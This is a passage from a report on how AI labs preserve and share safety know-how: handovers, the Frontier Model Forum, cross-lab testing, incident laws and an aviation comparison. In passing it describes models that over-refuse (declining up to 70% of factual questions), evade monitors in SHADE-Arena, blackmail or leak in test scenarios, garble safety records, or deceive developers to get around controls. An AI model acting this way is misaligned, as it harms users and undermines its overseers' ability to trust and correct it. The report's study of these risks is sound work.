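Ekelhart and colleagues call it "expertise capture" when a worker's judgement becomes part of an AI system that the employer controls. A worker's correction may be logged, then used as training data, and end up in the weights of a later model. Each step makes it harder to tell who contributed the correction or to remove it. When the worker leaves, they lose access while the company keeps the benefit. The company also has a fair claim, since it paid for the work and must protect its clients' secrets.

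One proposal is to record the source, purpose and confidentiality of each contribution when an AI system stores it. A company could then separate general lessons from confidential details, and follow a set procedure when someone leaves to decide what each side keeps. Its designers have not tested the scheme, and they accept that nobody can reliably remove one person's influence from a trained model. They meant it to be fair to workers, but the records would also help a successor decide whether to trust an old warning, because they would show who wrote it and where it came from. The successor would have no such record for a lesson that survives only in a model's weights.

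Sundaresan's proposal, Hivemind, leaves knowledge with individuals. Each person's AI assistant keeps a private memory of decisions and reasons from that person's work. If two colleagues agree to connect, their assistants can query each other about the subjects each has chosen to share. A central server helps route the questions but can't read the contents. When someone leaves, their assistant's memory becomes a read-only archive for a set period, and colleagues who already had access can still search it.

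This could suit AI labs, where staff already do much of their work with AI agents and so leave a record of their reasons. But a successor who joins after the expert has left may not have access to the archive. The memory also contains only what came up during work with an assistant. Sundaresan ran a prototype on a single machine and did not measure whether it benefited a workplace.

Sundaresan chose this design to protect privacy, suspecting that people will contribute less to a central store if managers can watch everything they add. The evidence for this is mixed. In one study, monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing. The design also conflicts with security because a server that can't read the contents can't fully record who saw what. Sundaresan accepts that companies required to keep such records would need to change the design. A lab that had just investigated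 a leak would probably want the same change.

Junior staff may learn less if a machine answers their questions. One professor in the CHOIR interviews opposed the idea entirely, because a student's question about working hours was a chance to find out why the student was asking. Lee, Zhang and colleagues say that designers can't judge an AI system's decision if they have never struggled with a similar one, and that some designers already can't explain why an AI-generated solution works. After relying on a chatbot for several years, a safety team could have good records but no one who can tell when those records are wrong.

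A lab that uses its models to maintain its safety records depends on those models to preserve knowledge about how to control them. If a model did this work badly, it could garble or leave out a warning without anyone noticing. Access to all the safety records could also give a model information about how staff test it and which safeguards have failed. It would be sensible to keep the most sensitive records away from the models they concern, and to have people compare a sample of the models' answers with the original documents.

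| Practice | Type of loss it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, vesting and bonuses | Departures | Weak: no public comparison with and without them | Rivals can cover the loss, and large gains let people retire |
| Non-compete terms | Departures to rivals | Weak as a way to keep know-how | Void in California, and the person stops work anyway |
| Paired work and overlapping handovers | Departures, unwritten judgement | Moderate, from teams outside AI labs | Takes two people's time, and the lab must replace each leaver |
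| Exit interviews | Knowledge nobody recorded | Very weak | The leaver has to guess what others don't know |
| Rotating roles | Dependence on one person | Weak | One year gives little experience of rare failures |
| Decision records | Missing reasons | Moderate that missing reasons cause harm, weak that records prevent it | People don't write or update them |
| Safety cases | Missing reasons, disuse | Weak as a form of memory | Staff can copy an old case without rethinking it |
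| System cards | Missing records of tests | Weak as a form of memory | Leave out internal history, and sometimes appear late or never |
| Automatic checks | Departures, disuse | Moderate: a scan found errors that staff had missed | Staff can forget the reason and delete the check |
| AI-based memory | Records nobody can find | Weak for safety work: small trials and untested proposals | Can't supply reasons nobody recorded, and can hide questions from colleagues |

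## Practices for sharing safety know-how between labs

If three labs know why a safeguard exists, the field keeps that knowledge even if one of them forgets. For illustration, if each lab independently had a 30% chance of losing the lesson within five years, the chance that all three would lose it would be under 3% (0.3^3). In practice, the chance is probably higher because labs hire from one another and change their methods at about the same time. A lab that doesn't know it has forgotten something also benefits little from another lab's knowledge of it.

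Labs that keep safety research to themselves repeat each other's work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post based partly on conversations with current and former lab staff, uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important findings for commercial reasons. A lab might want a reputation as the only safe one, or a head start if regulation tightens. It might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it. According to the post, ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished work, and the post offers little evidence that labs act on the commercial motives. Whatever the reason, each lab needs its own team for each problem. Outside researchers have to guess what the labs are doing, and may avoid an obvious topic because they wrongly assume a lab has covered it.

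Some duplication between labs is useful, because a team that works out a method for itself will probably understand it better than one that reads about it, and a second attempt can expose a mistake in the first. Repeating an accident is harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that graders had seen their models' reasoning during training, and a one-sentence warning from whichever lab noticed first could have prompted the other to look.

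### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data
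- threats, such as people trying to steal a model or tamper with it
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive through its exchange only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. The Forum planned to include other frontier labs, but so far only the six members had taken part.

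Outsiders can't check how well this works. The full agreement isn't public (*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*), and the Forum's updates don't give the number of items members have exchanged or describe a specific improvement.

The agreement suits knowledge about attackers better than knowledge about a lab's own mistakes. A lab could perhaps report as a "weakness" that a grader sees the model's reasoning, but the Forum's examples of weaknesses are all ways of attacking a model or getting around its safeguards. Members also have a financial incentive to share information about attackers that they lack for telling rivals about their own training mistakes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have used the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a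 cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The copies may lack safeguards, so this is partly a safety problem, but US officials also estimate that it costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) published a parallel report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab used the other's public API, and each switched off some external filters that would have blocked the tests.

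Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, such as planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini generally resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models. In OpenAI's tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

The exercise also showed how much testing depends on knowing the particular model. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and the software handled tools such as file access through plain text instead of OpenAI's dedicated system. Almost certainly for this reason, GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Someone who worked with OpenAI's models every day would probably have expected the problem.

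Neither lab could see how the other had trained its models. For example, OpenAI could read Opus 4's reasoning during the tests, but it could not have learned from this whether graders had seen such reasoning in training.

OpenAI reported that the tests were fairly straightforward to run, though it thought standard software would make them easier. Bowman and colleagues, however, said that direct coordination took substantial logistical work, and they expected such coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.

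Early in 2026, lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a binding agreement for further tests, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. The outcome is unclear. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), by an investment columnist, cited a report that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Both companies declined to comment.

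Under the reported terms, neither company would have kept the other's data. This would have protected secrets, but if "data" included the test transcripts, a tester who changed jobs would have left behind conclusions that their successor could not check.

Ehsan suggests that liability also discourages labs from agreeing to test each other's models. If a rival warns a lab in writing about a fault and the lab releases the model anyway, anyone who sues can show that the lab knew. A lab that never agrees to the tests has no such record, so Ehsan expects cross-testing to last only if regulators require it of every lab.

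### Publication and open tools

Bowman and colleagues think releasing test materials openly scales more easily than joint testing. Anthropic has released SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. It has also released scenarios that test whether a model will resort to blackmail or leak documents. Other labs can use these without negotiating a contract, and new Anthropic employees can use them years after the people who wrote them have left.

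Tools can also carry hidden assumptions. Anthropic's researchers designed the blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems and had to modify them before testing o3 and o4-mini. A lab that didn't know this might run the original version on its own model and be too reassured by a low score.

People from different labs sometimes do research together and publish it. For example, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines to generate more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Co-authors also learn how their collaborators choose problems and judge odd results, which people who only read the paper do not learn.

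Some labs limit what their researchers can publish, but much practical knowledge would go unpublished even without those limits. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that researchers may not bother to write up engineering work that builds on published methods. A check that scrambles a model's reasoning would probably be this kind of work.

### Outside reviewers

A reviewer can ask a lab for information missing from its report. When Redwood Research read OpenAI's draft report on graders that had seen models' reasoning, it could not evaluate some of the main claims. OpenAI then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions. But OpenAI kept the scale of the training secret for commercial reasons, which Redwood considered the report's most important omission. Redwood concluded that the report would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

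Dario Amodei has acknowledged the same problem with Anthropic's long risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He wants labs to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic already works with evaluators who have inside access, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has pledged to match this, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.

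Evaluators who work inside several labs could also carry lessons between them. They could not describe one lab's accident to another, but they could ask, "Have you checked what your graders can read?" That question reveals almost nothing confidential and might be enough to pass on the lesson. Lab staff also need to know what they may tell evaluators. This was in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Groups such as METR and Redwood can also lose knowledge when their staff leave.

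An annual audit would probably pass on less know-how, since auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its rules. The companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Incident reports required by law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

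- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

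Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, their providers have had to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

These reports go to governments, so other labs may learn little from them. California exempts them from its public records law, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised. Neither law seems to cover an error like the exposed reasoning, which caused no known injury and involved no known deception by a model.

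*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system that would cover such errors better. Developers would report incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to governments, independent experts and each other. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how developers train their models. Developers would have to contribute information to receive it, which would discourage free-riding.

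The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules. Still, the concern is reasonable, because a company's lawyers might well advise it to say nothing.

In November 2026, California's governor released recommendations to widen incident reporting and require independent testing, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. It would set rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are not yet known (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier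 AI*, 2026).

### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

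The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA receives the reports, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
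2. An experienced analyst reads it and may phone the person for more detail.
3. NASA removes anything that could identify the person and returns the part of the form with their name on it.
4. NASA adds reports to a public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

Federal regulations bar the FAA from using safety reports filed with NASA to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes, which the reporting system excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

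NASA also ran the lessons database that its project managers neglected. The contrast suggests that people report more when they get something in return. Pilots who file a report get some protection from penalties, but for NASA managers, submitting a lesson mostly meant extra work.

AI has no equivalent system. Companies exchange information through the Forum, and the incident laws mainly require reports from companies, so an engineer's account may have to pass through managers and lawyers before it is shared. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but a small fault in a training script would rarely qualify as one.

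Anonymity would also be harder to maintain. If the Forum's six members set up a similar system, a lab reading another's report would know it came from one of five companies, and the technical details might reveal which one. Protecting staff from a regulator would not be enough either, because an AI engineer may worry more about being fired or sued by their employer. The labs would have to agree in advance on what staff could report.

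### Competition law, secrecy and capabilities

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on or tell each other. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of breaking this law can stop labs from cooperating on safety. American regulators made the legal position less clear in 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

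The legal risk depends on what the labs are doing together. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower development, and the heads of rival labs expressed support. Paying chatbot users then brought a class action in September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. A warning about a faulty grader is very different because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. But cautious lawyers may respond to a case like the class action by discouraging all contact between labs.

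Lawmakers could exempt safety cooperation from competition law, or regulators could issue guidance on what the law already allows. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. Guidance is probably enough for sharing know-how, since the Forum's members already share it under narrow terms. A joint pause in development would be harder to fit within the law, and Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent one.

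Trade secrets are a harder problem because safety know-how can be commercially valuable. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes interviews with people at self-driving car companies, who saw their crash data as a competitive advantage. They also worried that the way they collected and labelled the data would reveal how their systems worked. Labs can often remove such details from a lesson, but a rival may need some of them to judge whether the lesson applies to its own models.

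Some safety findings also help labs build more capable models. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models behave as people intended. It also made chatbots commercially successful, which paid for more capabilities research. A lab could sincerely withhold a method to avoid speeding up capabilities research and still gain an advantage over its rivals. Lessons about failures, such as a check that delays every training run by forty minutes, are usually easier to share because rivals gain little commercially from them.

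Labs can more safely share failures that attackers could exploit, such as a working jailbreak, if they do so confidentially through the Forum, though each new member adds people who could leak the details.

### Which channels pass on judgement

Channels that involve conversation or joint work probably pass on more tacit knowledge than channels that only transfer documents. No study has measured this for AI labs, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how each channel works.

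| Channel | Who receives the information | What usually stays out | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Probably most of a lab's own training mistakes | Some, if specialists talk directly |
| Joint testing | The other lab, then the public | How each lab trained its models | Some about testing, little about training |
| Papers and open tools | Everyone | Trade secrets and routine engineering | Little, except between co-authors |
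| Evaluators with inside access | The evaluators, with a summary for the public | Whatever the lab withholds | Potentially a lot, but confidentiality limits what they can pass on |
| Incident reports required by law | Governments | Most near misses | Very little |

Felstead argues that labs that work together directly can share expertise hands-on and in more depth than is usually possible through an intermediary such as the Forum. Few other channels let staff from different labs work together for months.

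A shared document can still be useful if the person who receives it can ask questions. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot before they remove the pilot's name from the report. Labs could similarly attach a contact to each lesson they share. The contact should be a role, such as the current owner of the grading system, because the engineer who wrote the lesson may have left by the time anyone calls.
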